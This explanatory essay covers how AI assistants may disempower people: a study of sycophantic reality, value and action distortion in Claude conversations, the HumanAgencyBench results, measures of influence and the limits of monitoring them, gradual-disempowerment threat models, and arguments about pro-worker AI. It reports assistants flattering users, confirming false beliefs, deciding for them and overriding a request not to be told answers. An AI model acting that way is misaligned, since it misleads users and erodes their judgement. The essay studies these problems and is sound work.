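A person can keep all their skills and still come to rely on an AI for what they believe and decide. Sharma and colleagues call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Situational disempowerment is a different quantity from empowerment in bits, because a prisoner with few options can have none of it and a billionaire with many options can have a lot of it if they believe a flattering chatbot.

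Conversation records rarely show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. They looked for three forms of it:

| Category | Severe example |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms that workplace incidents and technical glitches prove a conspiracy against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The AI pronounces a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave, and the user accepts its verdicts without question |
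| Action distortion | The AI writes every message in a courtship, down to when to send it, and the user sends them unchanged |

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

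Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. The AI agreed enthusiastically with something the user already suspected far more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did.

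Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted in a way that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the AI, and people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it.

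In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was lower than average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means training an assistant with this model wouldn't remove the problem.

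The measures of power would catch only part of an assistant's influence on a person's judgement. Someone who wrongly thinks their colleagues are spying on them will do things that don't get them what they want. If the assistant's model of the person includes that belief, the person's goal-attainment power falls. But the measure counts possible goals and ignores which one the person holds. An assistant could talk somebody out of a career they loved without changing their score, provided they could still pursue it if they wanted to.

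Effective empowerment has a different weakness. ESR rewards an assistant only when the person's action improves its prediction of the future. If a person always sends whatever the assistant drafts, the draft already predicts the message, so the person's action adds no information. ESR would therefore discourage the assistant from writing everything the person sends, but it would equally discourage giving directions to a lost driver who always follows them.

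In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) suggests preparing users instead. The proposed course has learners experience AI failures firsthand, starting with low-stakes tasks, in the hope that they will later recognise flattery and false confidence. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has properly tested whether this works.

### Testing whether assistants support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistant's side of the conversation. It defines human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. The benchmark has 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 language model marks each reply out of ten, subtracting points for specified faults. The averages below cover 25 models.

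| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and has to trade it against money or other ordinary benefits | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39% |
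| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% |

The result for learning is perhaps the most surprising, because the user has asked not to be told the answer. In one example, a statistics student wants help working out why a figure keeps falling when they add variables to a model. The typical reply to such questions explained everything and then stated the answer, so the assistants failed to follow the user's instruction as well as failing to teach.

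No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores and were the most likely to leave major decisions to the user, averaging 60 per cent against 18 per cent for xAI's. But they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25 per cent. A model that tends to question its user will do well when someone asks whether to quit their job, but the same tendency will lower its score when someone sincerely holds an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes.

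Newer models weren't consistently better. Twelve of the older models scored under 10 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while several of the latest scored between 62 and 81 per cent. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94 per cent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 13 per cent. The published results first covered 20 models and later 25, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

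Sturgeon and colleagues checked o3's marking against the judgements of 468 people. Individuals agreed only weakly with one another about which replies deserved deductions (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), and o3's marks agreed better with their average (0.58). This supports using o3 as a marker, but the weak agreement between individuals also shows how much people disagree about what supporting agency means. For example, an experienced user may well prefer a useful guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion.

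Each test covers a single reply to an imaginary person, so the tests don't measure whether anyone learned more or decided better. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train on the scores. An assistant could get the top score for encouraging learning by asking guiding questions that wouldn't help a real student learn.

### Learning from an assistant

It would be a mistake to stop assistants from influencing people altogether, because a teacher who has no influence on a student has taught them nothing. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far an agent's surroundings shape what it does. They call this plasticity:

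plasticity = I(observations → actions)

The arrow stands for directed information, which measures how much earlier observations help predict later actions, beyond what the agent's past actions predict. A person who does the same thing whatever they see or hear has zero plasticity. If an assistant is equally likely to recommend any of four books and the person always reads the one it recommends, the person's plasticity is 2 bits.

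Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its surroundings' empowerment over it. The agent observes what its surroundings do, so both terms measure the same flow of information. In two-player poker, for example, Bob observes Alice's bets. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from and the more she can influence Bob's play. Similarly, when a person talks only to an assistant, their plasticity in that conversation equals the assistant's empowerment over them.

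The total influence that a person and an assistant can have on each other is limited. In ten exchanges where each side says only yes or no, the two influences can add up to at most 10 bits. If the person obeys ten random instructions from the assistant, the assistant has all 10 bits of influence and the person has none, and the reverse is true if the assistant obeys ten random instructions from the person.

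The limit applies only within the same stretch of time. A student can spend a term learning from an assistant and then use what they learned for years. High plasticity during a lesson is therefore not a concern if the lesson leaves the student able to do more afterwards, including without the assistant.

Teaching and manipulation can have the same amount of influence when it is measured in bits. One assistant knows which of four bridges is open and tells a traveller, who then crosses it. Another picks one of four political parties at random and persuades the traveller to vote for it. Both have 2 bits of influence. Telling them apart requires checking whether the assistant was truthful and whether the traveller would still stand by the choice after learning how it came about.

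A monitor using this measure could also miss influence completely. Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is always zero when the surroundings are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same history in the same way. An assistant that always told the same lie would have no measured influence on people, even if everyone believed it. Detecting the effect requires comparing the lie with other things the assistant might have said.

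Researchers could make that comparison by randomly varying how an assistant responds, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two chatbots, and later testing what people can do without it. They could also ask people what they now believe and whether they regret any decisions. The trial would have to run for months, because people who have just taken an assistant's advice often don't yet know whether it was good.

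## Competition, company commitments and the economy as a whole

Assistants that each give their own user more control can still leave people in general with less. Suppose 200 people are competing for 20 jobs. If each person has time to apply for five, each job gets 50 applications on average. If assistants let everyone apply for all 20, each job gets 200, but the average chance of being hired is still one in ten. *Human empowerment in an ai society*, a forum essay on the ways people lose influence, points out that employers with too many applicants fall back on simple signals such as years of education, so some people may be worse off.

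The problem is harder when it involves work. Suppose every bakery owner in a town gets an AI assistant that can bake, deliver and keep the accounts without staff. Each owner can now do more, but one who keeps the staff out of loyalty has to charge more for bread and may go out of business. The bakers who lose their jobs may have equally good assistants, but they can't sell what those assistants do because everyone else's assistant does it too. Their measured empowerment still stays high as long as they can pay for the assistant.

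### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its civilisation in roughly this way, without any AI seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
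3. If AI supplies the work and the thought, people lose the implicit influence, and their explicit influence weakens as well.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Wealth, for example, buys political influence, which then protects the wealth.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

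"Gradual Disempowerment" extends Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap from workers' bargaining power to states and culture. The extension to states matters most. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would lose less by neglecting schools and hospitals. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can resign, but obedient machines would do neither. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

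Countries that depend on oil are the closest thing to a test of the argument, and they give it mixed support. Governments that can fund themselves from oil often make little effort to win their citizens' consent. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained democratic and generous. That suggests a lot depends on which institutions are in place when the need for people's work fades. Even oil states still need people to teach, drive and police, so none of them is as extreme as the scenario in the argument.

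A less familiar argument is that automation would remove one check on harmful cultural beliefs. Until now, a society whose beliefs stopped its members from working would grow poor and lose ground to its neighbours. Once machines do the work, it could hold such beliefs and still be rich.

### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the fullest published objection. It holds that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power rather than none. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the machines and collect the income from them. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

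If automation raised output enough, a modest tax could replace the wages people lost. In a simple example, 100 people produce 100 units of income a year. Wages make up 60 units, shared equally, and ten of the people, the owners, share the other 40. Machines then take over all the work, output triples, and all the income goes to the owners. A 20 per cent tax, shared equally, would give each person 0.6 units, the same as their old wage. The owners would still have about five times as much as before.

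So people could keep their incomes fairly cheaply. But 90 of the 100 would now depend on a payment that the other ten have reason to cut, the weak position Brynjolfsson warned about. If the payment were cut, they might starve, unlike someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage.

Even under this objection, states could lose their reason to look after ordinary citizens, and wealth is expected to become highly concentrated. The objection is that heads of government and the owners of AI companies probably wouldn't lose power too, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and agree to stop it. It includes an estimate that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a serious objection to calling the process a separate threat to humanity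 as a whole, but it is closer to agreement with the concern that people in general would lose their influence.

The dispute about the people at the top depends largely on whom the AI is aligned to. A ministry's AI could reliably follow the ministry's rules while the minister merely signed the results. Defenders of the argument point to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he can neither set nor spend. Critics reply that kings didn't lose their powers so quietly, since Charles I was executed and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his execution.

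*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. A well-aligned AI might govern better than people do. That addresses concerns about results, but not people's wish to have a say in decisions.

Another objection is that a slow process leaves people time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents that would let them accumulate resources, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and for including only feedback loops that make things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, strike or vote for bans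 long before machines can replace them, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from that anticipation as well as from the technology.

This seems right about the early stages, but some forms of resistance lose their force as automation proceeds. A strike by every driver would stop a city's deliveries while people do the driving, but would hardly matter once they did only a twentieth of it. Votes keep their force for longer, provided that officials and police still act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals fit this timing, since they include measuring how much influence people have over major institutions and limiting AI's role in some of them before that influence is gone.

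### Why a person in the loop becomes expensive

People might hand over this much work because a system that waits for a person is slower and costs more than one that doesn't. Gwern had made this case by 2017 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replying to a proposal that AI should only give advice and leave people to act on it. Such an AI would be a tool, like a route planner, rather than an agent, like a self-driving car.

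Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools: speed and learning. If a person's approval takes half the time of each stock trade, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the pace, and a rival firm that doesn't require approval will be far ahead. An agent can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect, so it should become more capable than an AI that relies on what people give it. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool.

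Advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, went through the stages that Gwern's argument predicts. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank to preparing opening moves. Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules never change and every game has a clear result. Ordinary chess between people is still popular because spectators want to watch people play.

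Outside games, whether a person stays in the process depends on what mistakes cost and who pays for them. Suppose a mistake costs £1,000, and a £30 review by a person catches half of all mistakes. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the review saves £50 on average, which is more than it costs. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the review saves only £10, so a firm that keeps it loses money. Now suppose £800 of the damage falls on strangers who can't claim it back. The firm will then drop the review even when the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, because the review saves the firm only £10.

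A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would keep the reviewer until the error rate fell to 6 per cent. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters can slow the change in this way, but expects the pressure to remain. The essay also describes a drawback of yielding to that pressure. Trading firms can keep only a few people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, as it did at Knight Capital, it can be hard for anyone to identify the problem before losses mount.

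The change may be uneven. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms whose people and machines work well together reduce the human share gradually. Under other conditions, a whole industry can switch to production by AI alone at once, when that becomes cheaper than production by firms that employ people. Better coordination among AI systems can move an economy from the first pattern to the second, so unemployment might rise slowly and then jump. This would make it risky to wait for problems before responding, because the slow phase would look manageable.

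Augmentation can add to the pressure before any of this happens. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI working alone. If the people in those teams have let the AI form their judgements, and the teams still outperform people without AI, more of the important work will come to reflect values that nobody really holds.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett welcome full automation, and founded the company Mechanize in 2025 to help automate all work. They expect enormous wealth to follow, and argue that people whose wages fall could live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. In their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, they add that nobody can steer AI towards augmentation for long. They argue that AI will help workers while its abilities are limited, but that machines that fully replace workers will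 be more competitive, so somebody will build them. As evidence that technology follows its own course, they point out that separate inventors, and even separate civilisations, often arrived at the same inventions.

Repeated invention shows that an idea was within reach, but not that everyone had to use it. Discussing the history of weapons, Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. Competition puts those who decline at a disadvantage, but governments set many of the terms of competition, including who pays for the damage in the example of the £30 review.

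### The case for pro-worker AI

The best-developed opposing case comes from Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This asks for capability and relevance together, and they acknowledge that many useful technologies fail to provide both. They distinguish five kinds:

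| Kind of technology | What it does |
|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Helps workers do their present tasks faster or better |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at what machines already do |
| Automating | Moves a task from a worker to a machine |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less trained people do a specialist's task |
| New task-creating | Creates work that calls for new human expertise |

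Only the last is unambiguously pro-worker. MIT Sloan's account of the paper gives the pulse oximeter as an example of levelling. A technician can now measure a patient's blood oxygen in moments, which once took several trained people, so the technician gains and the others' skills lose some value. Fibre-optic cables and automatic heating systems, by contrast, gave electricians new things to plan, install and repair.

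Acemoglu and colleagues show how the same goal can lead to different tools by imagining an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable maintenance. One AI tool would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through each repair, until robots could do the manual work too. Another would suggest tests to a trained mechanic, fill in the paperwork and generate practice cases. Both might keep the planes flying, but only the second would still require mechanics who know about planes.

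They also have an answer to the competitive argument. A tool that replaces an expert has to be nearly flawless, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A tool that helps an expert can be useful long before that, as a stethoscope helps a doctor without diagnosing anything. So while AI remains unreliable, helping experts should be the better business, though this advantage shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes.

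Acemoglu and colleagues think firms mostly aren't buying pro-worker tools, even where those tools would be good for business, and that the market is failing for several reasons. One is that a firm may automate to stop sharing its profits with workers. Suppose a worker earns £30 an hour and could earn £20 elsewhere, while a machine does the same job for £27. The firm automates because it saves £3 an hour, even though the worker loses £10 and the two together are £7 worse off. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, because a tool that makes staff more essential also strengthens the union.

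Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have learned to build and sell automation software, and start-ups that depend on their platforms tend to follow them. Some workers resist tools that would require them to learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that are better than people at everything. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same criticism. In the French translation of that essay, *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, Acemoglu (2026) mentions joining thousands of economists and AI researchers in signing *We Must Act Now*, an appeal to politicians and technology leaders.

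Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine remedies. Governments could steer the use of AI in health care and education, which together make up about 24 per cent of America's GDP, and could hire people who understand the technology. They could fund promising tools through grants and hold competitions for the best ones. They could also change the tax code so that it no longer favours machines. Suppose a job costs £100 when a person does it and £110 when a machine does. Taxes of 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on machines raise those costs to £125 and £115.50, so the firm chooses the machine, although it costs more before tax. The other proposals are stronger competition policy, more say for workers, legal protection for workers' expertise and looser occupational licensing.

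The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, shares the aim of spreading income more equally. But in *wtf is pro worker ai* he objects that the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. His objection has some force when applied to particular tools. Acemoglu and colleagues praise Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides low-paid cleaners through their work, and criticise the app that Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. Yet they guess that the two use much the same technology, and they can't predict whether employers will use the first like the second. They also judge an AI search tool for patent examiners to be pro-worker if examiners use the time it saves to judge inventions more thoroughly, but say it may simply save labour if the patent office uses it to process the same work with fewer examiners.

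Another of their examples fits the definition less well than they suggest. A Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot that makes phone calls for drivers with impaired hearing. These drivers caught up with other drivers in reviews and overtook them in performance. This is an excellent use of AI, but it affects the other drivers as expertise-levelling does, because they now face more capable rivals.

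A developer can't make a model pro-worker through training alone, because employers can use the same model to empower workers or replace them. The definition is more useful to employers and governments for assessing a whole workplace, including whether people are doing anything new.

### When helping a worker trains the replacement

Better augmentation tools may even speed up replacement. For example, a building inspector might use an AI assistant to write reports. When the assistant proposes the wrong cause for a damp wall, the inspector rejects it, orders a different test and records the true cause. The inspector has done a better job, but if the software company or the employer keeps the record, it can use this example of the judgement the AI lacked to train the next version.

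This matters most in work where data is scarce, because the lack of data is often what has prevented automation. A rule that the model may only assist people wouldn't help much, because once a model has learned to diagnose damp, an employer can use it with or without an inspector.

Legal protection for expertise, one of the nine remedies, addresses this directly, and Brynjolfsson's worry about companies owning what used to be in workers' heads also supports it. But individual rights may not be enough. If there are 1,000 inspectors and a developer needs records from 50, one inspector's refusal changes nothing, and each has reason to sell before the others do. At least 951 would have to refuse together to block the developer. They could do that only through a union or another body that bargains for all of them, and even that would fail if the developer could get similar records abroad.

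### What AI companies have written down

Several AI companies have included human agency or empowerment in their published principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its description of how models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

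A company might ask a model to build a payroll system so that it can dismiss twelve clerks. The instruction is clear and legal, and serving the company's intent means building the system. The clerks' agency suffers, but the company's managers have agency too. Such a text therefore needs to specify whose agency counts when they conflict, which a list of five values doesn't do.

Anthropic's constitution, its description of how Claude should act and why, was published in January 2026 and goes into more detail about the person being helped. It says Claude should support people's empowerment by default, respect choices that it wouldn't make itself, and avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy to rely on Claude rather than learn to write it. These passages protect users from an overbearing or addictive assistant,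 which is roughly what HumanAgencyBench tests too, but they don't protect the twelve clerks, who aren't using the assistant.

The constitution addresses one part of the argument about gradual disempowerment. It says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some soldiers and officials would. That commitment is valuable if training can make Claude keep it. But it covers only illegitimate power, so it doesn't apply when firms lawfully replace their workers with AI, one firm after another.

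It would be odd to want a model that refused to automate payroll. Clerks have no special claim to that work over everyone who would benefit from cheaper services, and a model that decided which jobs people should keep would have a great deal of power over them. That decision belongs with employers, workers and governments, so a principle of human agency in a model's instructions can't replace economic policy.

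A few companies have made augmentation their whole purpose. The company humans&, whose founders include former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work together. Its principle is that AI should empower people and not replace them. This principle governs what the company builds, but its customers could still use better tools for teamwork to run smaller teams.

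A company can support every user's agency, including that of its own staff, while the share of the work that people lead goes down. Claude led an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, according to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Nothing in the constitution conflicts with Claude leading this work. The researchers handed it over voluntarily and presumably achieve more as a result.

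### How long people will stay complementary

Predictions about how long AI will still need people differ by a decade or more. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years, mainly because the last stretch of reliability is the hardest and organisations are slow to change. In speech recognition, for example, Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of a corporate takeover, poor choices of market and incompatible systems.

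Others have moved the opposite way. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics.

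Erdil is more cautious, despite co-founding a company to bring about full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu is predicting how much work AI will be able to take over completely, Patel what it will be able to do at its best, and Erdil when it will be able to do everything. An AI could match the best patent examiner in 2030 and still have replaced few examiners by 2036. Even so, Acemoglu's figure looks too low. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months, which is very different from the history of speech recognition. But this is easiest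 at an AI company, where staff know the tools and do much of their work on a computer, and it will take longer in a hospital or on a building site.

The date matters to anyone who invests in human skill. A person who starts a four-year course at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2030. If Patel is right, AI will by then match the best people in the field, and the graduate will depend on employers being slow to adopt it. On Erdil's median estimate, the graduate has about ten years in which some human work is still needed, though not necessarily theirs. Employers who train staff face the same calculation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that firms see little point in pro-worker tools if they expect machines to overtake people within a few years. If enough firms think so, fewer people will learn the skills that would have kept them useful, making the forecast partly self-fulfilling.
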